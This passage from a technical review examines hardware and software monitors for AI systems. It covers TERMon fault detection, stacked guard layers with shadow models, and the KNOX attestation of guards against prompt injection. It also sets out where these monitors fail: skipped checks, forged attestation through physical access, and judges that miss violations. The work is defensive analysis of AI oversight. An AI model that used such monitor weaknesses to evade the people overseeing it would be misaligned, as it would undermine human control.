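For the harmful version that was hardest to detect, p is 0.665, so P is 74%, and an alarm is at least 99% likely within twelve pictures. For an undamaged network, p is 0.0103 and P is about 0.03%, which would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes with a camera that takes ten pictures a second. Requiring four flags in six pictures would increase the time between false alarms to about 11 days, and would still catch the hardest-to-detect harmful version within twelve pictures 94% of the time.

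In practice, false alarms could be more frequent under either rule. Consecutive camera images show nearly the same scene, so one difficult scene could produce several flags in a row.

### Logic, delay and power

Sateesan and Dushku used an AMD Zynq-7020, which combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, a block of circuits that engineers can rewire. The monitor takes up 7.0% of the FPGA's logic blocks and 5.8% of its one-bit registers, and uses none of its memory blocks or multipliers. It produces a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed. These figures come from the finished circuit layout.

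Estimated power use is 151 milliwatts, of which only 47 come from the circuit's activity. The rest is static power, which the chip draws whenever it is on. Over a day of continuous use, the 47 milliwatts add up to 1.1 watt-hours, about 7.5% of a 15 watt-hour phone battery. That would matter in a small battery-powered device, but hardly at all in a vehicle.

Running a second copy of the AI's circuit and comparing the two results takes far more power than TERMon does. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 circuits on the same type of chip, including parts of neural networks. Duplication at least doubled the logic and raised average power from 2.98 to 5.79 watts. The extra 2.81 watts are about 19 times TERMon's total power. Duplication can catch any fault that changes the output of one copy, including subtle ones that TERMon might miss. It would not catch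 a mistake caused by a misleading picture, because both copies would make the same mistake.

TERMon's figures leave out the time and energy needed to calculate the eight numbers sent to the monitoring circuit. Sateesan and Dushku haven't published these measurements, so the monitor's true overhead is unknown. In the prototype, the main processor runs the neural network and also calculates the numbers, which requires going through every pixel and two layers of activations. TERMon therefore still competes with the AI for the processor and depends on software to report the numbers correctly. The researchers plan to move this step into the FPGA, which seems feasible because most of the numbers need only a running total, a count or a maximum.

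The amount of storage also depends heavily on the number of classes. With C classes, each of the eight numbers needs 2C thresholds of 16 bits. Each of the C patterns has 16C positions and needs two bits for each position, one for the value and one to mark whether it matters:

bits = 8 × 2C × 16 + C × 16C × 2 = 256C + 32C²

Storing the separate patterns takes 5,760 bits for ten classes. A hundred classes need 345,600 bits, more than three times the number of one-bit registers on the whole chip, and a thousand need about 4 megabytes. The designer would then have to use a specialised lookup memory or give up the separate patterns.

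Giving up the class patterns might not be a great loss. A single set of ranges for all classes needs only 288 bits and detected the damaged 32-bit weights just as well. The class patterns helped mainly with one kind of altered picture, raising detection from 4.1% to 16.1%.

### A second layer of silicon

Kurshan and colleagues want a monitor that can do more than compare numbers with recorded ranges. In their proposal, signals would pass through the guard layer as follows:

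1. Sensors on the AI chip measure the temperature, power, electrical noise and activity of each block of circuits.
2. Short vertical connections carry the readings to the guard layer.
3. The guard layer looks for unusual patterns, such as a burst of activity in the part of the chip that processes images.
4. Shadow models, which are additional AI models on the guard layer, process the same kind of input as the main model, in some versions from separate sensors. The guard layer checks whether the main model behaves as expected.
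5. If the guard layer decides that the main model is compromised, a shadow model takes over. The device can also change which sensors it uses, or continue without a network connection.

The fifth step resembles a robot's switch to a fallback controller, except that the replacement is another neural network instead of a simple, well-tested program.

The proposal includes no energy figures and no detection or false positive rates. Its area estimate covers only the vias, the vertical wires that pass through the silicon. According to Kurshan and colleagues, 100,000 vias, each 3 micrometres wide, would take up 0.47% of a 150 mm² chip. This excludes the space between the vias. They are spaced 10 micrometres apart, so a grid of 100,000 would extend over 10 mm², or 6.7% of the chip, and designers would have to fit other circuits around them.

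Three of the four arrangements in the proposal avoid this problem because they need no extra vias through the AI chip. But all four need the guard layer, which the area estimate doesn't include. A guard layer as large as the AI chip would double the amount of silicon.

The guard layer would add an estimated 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of mid-range and high-end systems and close to 60% to that of the cheapest, according to the proposal. These percentages are roughly what we'd expect if the layer cost about the same in every system, since the systems considered differ in cost by a factor of 20. Owners of cheap devices would therefore pay the highest percentage for a hardware monitor, and their devices also have the least spare computing power for a software one.

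Failed chips would add to the price. Emma and Kursun (2025) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design*, first published in 2009, that selecting only working chips before stacking is too expensive for mass production. If 95% of AI chips and 95% of guard layers work, only about 90% of randomly bonded pairs will work, and a faulty guard layer can ruin a good AI chip.

### Heat between the layers

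Stacking makes chips harder to cool because heat has to pass through more material. Manufacturers also thin the silicon, which makes it harder for heat to spread sideways. In Emma and Kursun's simulation, halving the silicon's thickness raised the peak temperature by about 50°C at the same power density.

More recent estimates for an added layer are lower. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, simulated a data-centre processor with memory stacked on top. Inserting one more layer of logic between them raised the peak temperature from 118.7°C to 122.6°C. *From Buffers to Registers* (2026) estimates a temperature rise of about 2.8°C inside a 13-watt stack of four AI layers, which is closer to what an edge device might use.

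At such low power, getting heat out of the device may be a bigger problem than moving it between layers. *From Buffers to Registers* assumes that the chip's package warms by 2.5°C for every watt. At that rate, a guard layer that used 2 watts to run shadow models would make the whole stack about 5°C hotter. If the AI chip was already at its temperature limit, it would have to slow down, even though the guard layer has its own processors.

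The order of the layers can help with cooling. TechInsights' *AMD Flips 3D V-Cache in New Ryzen 7 9800X3D Champion Gaming CPU* describes how AMD moved a layer of extra memory from above a processor to below it, which improved cooling and allowed higher clock speeds. Putting a guard layer underneath the AI chip would similarly leave the AI chip, which runs hotter, next to the cooling system.

### Recognising an attack from power and temperature

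Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, tested part of the idea, whether sensor readings can distinguish attacks from normal work. They ran six workloads on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre processor that can draw 350 watts, and recorded its sensors ten times a second:

| Workload | Average power | Reported use of the compute units | Clock speed |
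|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 W | 0% | 0–1,755 MHz |
| Training a network (simulated) | 349 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz |
| Running a network (simulated) | Below 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz |
| Cryptocurrency mining (simulated) | 87 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz |
| Copying data out (simulated theft) | 34 W | 0% | 210 MHz |
| Attack on the memory | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz |

These measurements come from real hardware, but not from a stacked controller, which nobody seems to have built. Ordinary software collected the readings, although a separate controller is meant mainly to avoid depending on such software. Benda and colleagues do not report a detection rate, a false positive rate, or the controller's area or power use.

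The averages differ, but this doesn't show that a monitor could reliably tell the workloads apart. Benda and colleagues say that no legitimate workload combines high clock speed and raised power with zero reported use of the compute units, as the mining workload does. Yet when their processor ran a network normally, its clock speed was even higher than during mining, and it also reported zero use. The two workloads differ most clearly in how fast they send data, at 627 kilobytes per second for the network and 41 for mining.

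Reported use for the simulated miner differed from the 99.7% reported for the training workload, even though both did the same kind of calculation. Benda and colleagues attribute the difference to how the processor scheduled the work, but a measurement error could also explain it.

A real device runs many more than three harmless programs, and some of them could resemble an attack. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) describes how noisy such hardware readings can be and cites a 2018 experiment that failed to distinguish malware from harmless programs using them.

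Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag only unusual hardware use. A language model presumably uses about as much power to write a dangerous answer as a harmless one of the same length. To tell them apart, the guard layer would need a model that can analyze the answer's text.

### A small model that checks a larger one

A shadow model can notice a wrong answer even if all the sensor readings are normal, because it works out an answer of its own. Li and colleagues tested a version of this without special hardware. In their design, a small checker network classifies each picture alongside the main network. If the two disagree, the main network processes the picture again, and the device accepts its second answer. The compute overhead is

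overhead = c + (1 − a)

where c is the checker's compute as a share of the main network's, and a is the share of pictures on which the two agree when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible checkers for a main network that is almost always right:

| Checker's compute (c) | Agreement (a) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 21% |
| 5% | 92% | 13% |
| 10% | 94% | 16% |

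The smallest checker has the highest overhead because it causes so many unnecessary repeats. In the experiments, checkers with an overhead of around 10% removed up to 90% of the risk from faults, weighted by how serious each mistake would be.

Repeating the calculation works only if the fault is gone by the second attempt. If the stored weights are corrupted, the main network is likely to make the same mistake again, and the device will accept it. TERMon is better suited to such lasting damage because it can detect the damage over many images, so an engineer could reasonably use both methods.

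A shadow model on a guard layer could take over after lasting damage, but the device would first have to decide which of the two models is wrong. With the 5% checker, the models would disagree on 8% of pictures even in a healthy system, which is almost once per second at ten pictures a second. If every disagreement triggered a takeover, the smaller, less accurate model would soon control a healthy device. The guard layer would need to wait for several disagreements in a row or find other evidence, which would delay its response to a real fault. A third model could settle disagreements by majority vote, but it would need still more silicon and power.

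The checking is much harder for language models, because two correct answers can use different words. Kurshan and colleagues suggest measuring semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several answers to the same question vary. With five answers, the device has to generate roughly five times as much text before it compares them. The method also detects uncertainty rather than danger, so a model that gives the same harmful answer every time would get a reassuring score.

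Running the shadow model on a processor already in the device avoids the extra silicon, but the processor may be too slow. Malik and colleagues used the Zynq-7020's ordinary processor to check a neural-network layer that ran on the FPGA. The FPGA finished the layer's 4,096 multiplications in 43.5 microseconds, and the processor took about 0.14 microseconds to repeat each one. In the same time, the processor could therefore check about 311 multiplications (43.5 / 0.14), or 7.6% of the total.

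The check covers the 30% of multiplications with the largest results, which included every one where an injected fault had changed the network's answer. Checking them takes 172 microseconds, about four times as long as running the layer itself. This timing is for an otherwise idle processor, which is unlikely on a busy robot.

### Does separate hardware end the circular problem?

A monitor on separate hardware can avoid competing with the AI for processor time. The particle-physics experiment Belle II uses a neural network on an FPGA to help decide, within a strict time limit, which collisions to record. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) concludes that additional monitors could run in parallel hardware without using any of the time allowed for that decision. TERMon would have the same advantage if dedicated circuits produced its eight numbers.

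Separate hardware also makes a monitor harder to disable through the software it watches, and gives the operator less reason to switch it off. Most of the monitor's cost is paid before the device is sold, so turning off a circuit like TERMon's would save only a few dozen milliwatts. The manufacturer, rather than the operator, then decides whether to leave the monitor out. If the guard layer really adds 60% to the cost of the cheapest devices, many manufacturers will probably omit it.

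Even on separate hardware, a guard layer shares the AI's battery and releases heat into the same enclosure, and a fault in the power supply could disable both. A fixed lookup needs so little power and cooling that separate hardware nearly solves the resource problem, although the lookup detects only departures from recorded behaviour. A shadow model can detect more, but it is a second AI on a device that may barely have enough power for the first. Separate hardware would mostly replace the shortage of processor time with a shortage of power, cooling and money.

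Each new version of the AI also needs new ranges, which the developer has to collect from thousands of uncorrupted runs. Writing these 720 bytes to the chip is easy, but on a mass-produced chip without an FPGA, nobody can add a ninth number if the original eight turn out to be the wrong ones. Developers could replace the shadow models on a guard layer, but only with models that fit the memory its designers chose years earlier. This is a serious limit for a car or a factory robot, which may stay in use for a decade while its AI changes every few months.

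Attackers may also be able to tamper with the monitor through its update mechanism. The owner would therefore want attestation that the monitor is still running the intended program.

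## Proving that the monitor ran: the KNOX design

An operator can save resources by skipping some of a monitor's checks or replacing it with a smaller model, and a customer or regulator can't detect this from outside. A signed log is weak evidence because the operator's own software writes and signs it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer.

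*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses attestation to produce a signed record of every check on an AI agent. It is meant for the "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act, where authorities observe an AI system before it goes on the market. Its reported overhead is below 1%, but this figure leaves out what are probably the two largest sources of overhead.

### How hardware attestation works

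A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Other software can stop a program in a TEE but shouldn't be able to read or change it. KNOX runs the agent and its monitor in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, and runs the language models on an Nvidia H100 processor with similar protection.

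Attestation has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** When a program loads, the TEE calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. **Signing.** The hardware signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program can include the hash of its own results in the signed report.
3. **Verification.** An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the program's hash with that of the version she expects.

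She can also send a random number for the report to include, which shows that the report isn't an old one.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this detects tampering. They changed the code of a safety check in 10 trials, the attestation report in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and verification detected every change.

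### The four guards

KNOX defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The threat model assumes that the attacker can manipulate only this outside content, that the server's operating system is untrusted, and that the agent's models are standard open ones from trusted sources. It excludes physical attacks.

KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner sees only the user's request and lists the tool calls it should require. The executor then carries out the task and reads outside material. Before each tool call, the monitor applies the relevant guards:

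| Guard | What it checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Whether the tool, its settings and its place in the sequence match the plan | Comparison of hashes |
| System call | Whether the agent asks the operating system only for files, network access and other resources that the plan needs | List of permissions, with filters in the operating system |
| Stop | Whether the agent has reached a time or resource limit, or received a stop signal | Fixed rule |
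| Regulation | Whether sharing personal data complies with EU data protection law (GDPR) or US health privacy law (HIPAA) | A language model acting as judge |

These guards could also stop an executor that departs from the plan on its own. They offer little protection against a bad planner, because the monitor checks the executor against the planner's plan.

### One email from request to signed record

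In an example from the KNOX paper, a user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to an auditor.

1. The planner lists two tool calls, one to summarise the file and one to email the auditor. KNOX calculates a hash of each, adds the guards and signs the resulting policy.
2. The executor summarises the file and proposes the email.
3. The monitor compares the hash of the proposed call with the hash in the plan. If hidden instructions in the file had changed the recipient, the hashes would differ and the monitor would block the email.
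4. The judge receives five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person the data describes, the type of data and the terms for sharing it. If it answers "non-compliant", the monitor blocks the email. If it answers "not applicable", a person has to check the case.
5. If the call passes all the guards, the tool sends the email. KNOX records the call, the verdicts and the result in an attested execution graph (AEG). A blocked call gets an entry too.
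6. At the end of the run, the hardware signs a summary of the whole AEG.

The summary includes the last value of a chain of hashes:

c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ m_i)

Here H is the hash function, m_i is the hash of entry i, and ‖ joins the values. Each value in the chain depends on the previous one, so deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the last value. A second hash covers the branches of the AEG when several agents work at once. Anyone could calculate a consistent chain for an invented run, so the chain is evidence only if the hardware signs it.

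The exact comparison in step 3 works only for details the planner can predict. In the example, the plan fixes the email's recipient but not its text, so the trajectory guard would accept a false summary. It would also block a sensible alternative the planner hadn't thought of. Duddu and colleagues accept such blocks in a sandbox, where a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether the agent is ready, but customers would find them much more annoying in everyday use.

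### Tests of the guards

The researchers took 333 tools in 40 toolkits, such as Gmail and Slack, from a public benchmark and turned them into functions that return placeholder answers. They built 400 test cases and ran them with three executor models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The workloads ranged from one task for one agent to six tasks for six agents.

The trajectory, system-call and stop guards made no mistakes. This was almost certain in advance for the trajectory guard, which only has to check whether two hashes differ. In a separate set of 100 system-call cases, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of violations because it can't observe what happens inside a tool. The operating system's filters stopped the rest.

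The regulation guard was less reliable:

| Executor | Violations blocked | Permitted disclosures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 7.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 10% |

The claim in the paper's summary that the monitor prevents any deviation is therefore wrong for Gemma. The researchers scored only cases in which the agent sent protected data, and they don't report the number of cases, so the true rates are uncertain.

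### Why four guards cost little more than one

With all four guards on, building the AEG and running the simple checks took 16 to 30 milliseconds (ms). The hardware attestation took 3.7 to 4.6 ms, and signing with a key kept inside the TEE took about 0.1 ms. In single-agent workloads, the total overhead was 0.023% to 0.083% of the baseline.

The overhead was highest in the most parallel workload, at 0.419%. Agents that work simultaneously finish sooner, but the AEG still has to cover all of them. This percentage is relative to the time taken by the slowest agent, so the overhead would be a smaller share of the total compute used by all the agents.

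The hardware signs only the final summary, so the guards share one attestation. Attesting each entry separately, at 4 ms each, would take 200 ms for a run with 50 entries. The guards also share the entries for each tool call, so an extra guard adds little more than its verdict.

Based on the tests of single guards, building four separate AEGs would take roughly 57 to 113 ms. The combined AEG took less time to build than the AEG for the regulation guard alone, which took 21 to 40 ms. Combining guards can't explain this difference, so the two tests probably used different mixes of tasks.

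### The judge and the TEE count as baseline

Duddu and colleagues don't include the judge's inference in any of their overhead categories, even though the judge has 9 billion parameters and reasons in writing before each verdict. They define the time for building the AEG and checking the guards as work done "with no model".

They seem to have included it in the baseline, though they don't state this. The baseline was 29 to 231 seconds in tests of the regulation guard, compared with 5.9 to 117 seconds for the trajectory guard. Each regulation case has two actions instead of one, which may explain part of the difference.

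The judge is part of the monitor, so its inference should count as overhead. Suppose that it writes as many tokens per verdict as the 8-billion-parameter executor writes per action. In the regulation tests, half of the actions disclose data and need a verdict, so the judge's overhead in compute would be

0.5 × 9 / 8 ≈ 56%

That is more than a hundred times the paper's highest reported overhead with all four guards on, 0.419%. If only one action in 50 disclosed data, the overhead would fall to about 2%. KNOX therefore shows that keeping signed evidence of the checks adds little overhead, though running the checks may add much more.

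The percentages also assume that the agent already runs in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues put the overhead of the TEE itself at less than 7% and cite three benchmarks. One of these, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found much larger costs on the same kind of hardware. To process as many tokens as without a TEE, an operator would need 17.7% more capacity for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% more for one with 30 billion. (The benchmark calls these figures drops in throughput, but it divides by the lower throughput. The actual drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.)

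Software settings can matter more than the hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured an overhead of 1–3% on newer Nvidia processors with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. They work for a confidential-computing company, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

A TEE can also require a bigger machine. Jin and colleagues rented one for $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a machine that could run their agent without a TEE. Most of the difference came from keeping the whole guard program and its operating system in protected memory.

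### Short tasks and small devices

A hardware attestation takes about the same time however long the task is, so it adds proportionally more overhead to short tasks. Small devices may also need longer for each attestation. *Building Trust in Data for IoT Systems* (2024) reports an average of 361 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, with a separate security chip.

| Task | Overhead at 4 ms per attestation | Overhead at 361 ms |
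|---|---|---|
| 60-second agent task | 0.007% | 0.6% |
| 2-second answer | 0.2% | 18% |
| One picture on Darvishi's board (12.8 ms) | 31% | 2,820% |

Attestation time can also grow with the amount of data the device has to measure. In simulations reported in *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026), attesting a smart meter took 3.9 seconds with 128 blocks of data and 27.1 seconds with 1,024.

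Many existing edge TEEs have too little memory for a language model. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Arm design that removes this limit. They used a prototype because no commercial hardware was available. The TEE added at most 5.15% to the running time. But a typical chatbot query to a 1-billion-parameter model took 278 seconds on the prototype even without the TEE, and 290 seconds with it. A modern phone should be much faster.

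A small device can reduce the overhead by attesting once a minute instead of once per result, but then the evidence may be up to a minute old. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an emergency vehicle that requests a change of traffic light, in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*. A roadside computer makes the decision and must show that nobody has altered its software. The researchers reject evidence older than the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction.

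A vehicle 100 m away travelling at 20 m/s will arrive in 5 seconds. If the roadside computer attests every 10 seconds, its latest evidence will be too old about half the time, even if the decision is instant. In simulations across a range of distances, speeds and evidence ages, a quarter of the cases failed, all because the evidence was too old.

### A valid record of a poor judge

When the regulation guard missed violations by the Gemma agent, KNOX could still produce a valid AEG. Attestation shows that a particular judge gave a particular answer, but not that the answer was right. As *AI Identity* (2026) points out, a TEE runs whatever code it receives.

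Llama Guard 3-8B, one of the monitors Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and 41% of its alarms were false. Users could have received valid proof that the monitor ran even in the cases it missed. Verification also requires the monitor's code to be public, which makes it easier for a dishonest developer to find its weaknesses.

Attestation can still help establish quality by connecting test results to the monitor in use. If a regulator tests a judge and finds a recall of 82%, she can use its hash to confirm that the same judge checked the agent. Without attestation, the developer could submit a good judge for testing and use a smaller one afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety test in a TEE so that outsiders can verify a model's score without seeing its weights, though a poor test would still produce an uninformative score.

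### What the verifier still has to trust

Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". With KNOX, the verifier ultimately has to trust Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and keys. The verifier must also check that the firmware is up to date. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let the host system take full control of a protected virtual machine.

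Physical access is a more difficult problem. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that attacks published in 2025 let someone with physical access to a server extract its secrets and, on Intel systems, forge attestation reports. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company's protections still do not cover such attacks. KNOX excludes them too, even though a company under investigation may own the server that produces the evidence. Sakurai proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a cloud provider, certify which machines it manages. Checking the certificate takes about 5 ms, but the verifier must trust that organisation to guard its machines.

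KNOX's attestation doesn't directly prove that the operating system's filters were installed, even though those filters stopped the 26% of system-call violations that the monitor missed. Duddu and colleagues leave that proof to future work, yet they claim elsewhere that a verifier can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy. To support this claim, KNOX would have to include the installed filters in its measurements.

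An AEG also can't show that a developer submitted every run. If the program crashes or someone kills it, the record in memory disappears. KNOX signs the policy before the run starts, so a regulator could require developers to submit each policy in advance, then ask about any that never led to a completed AEG.
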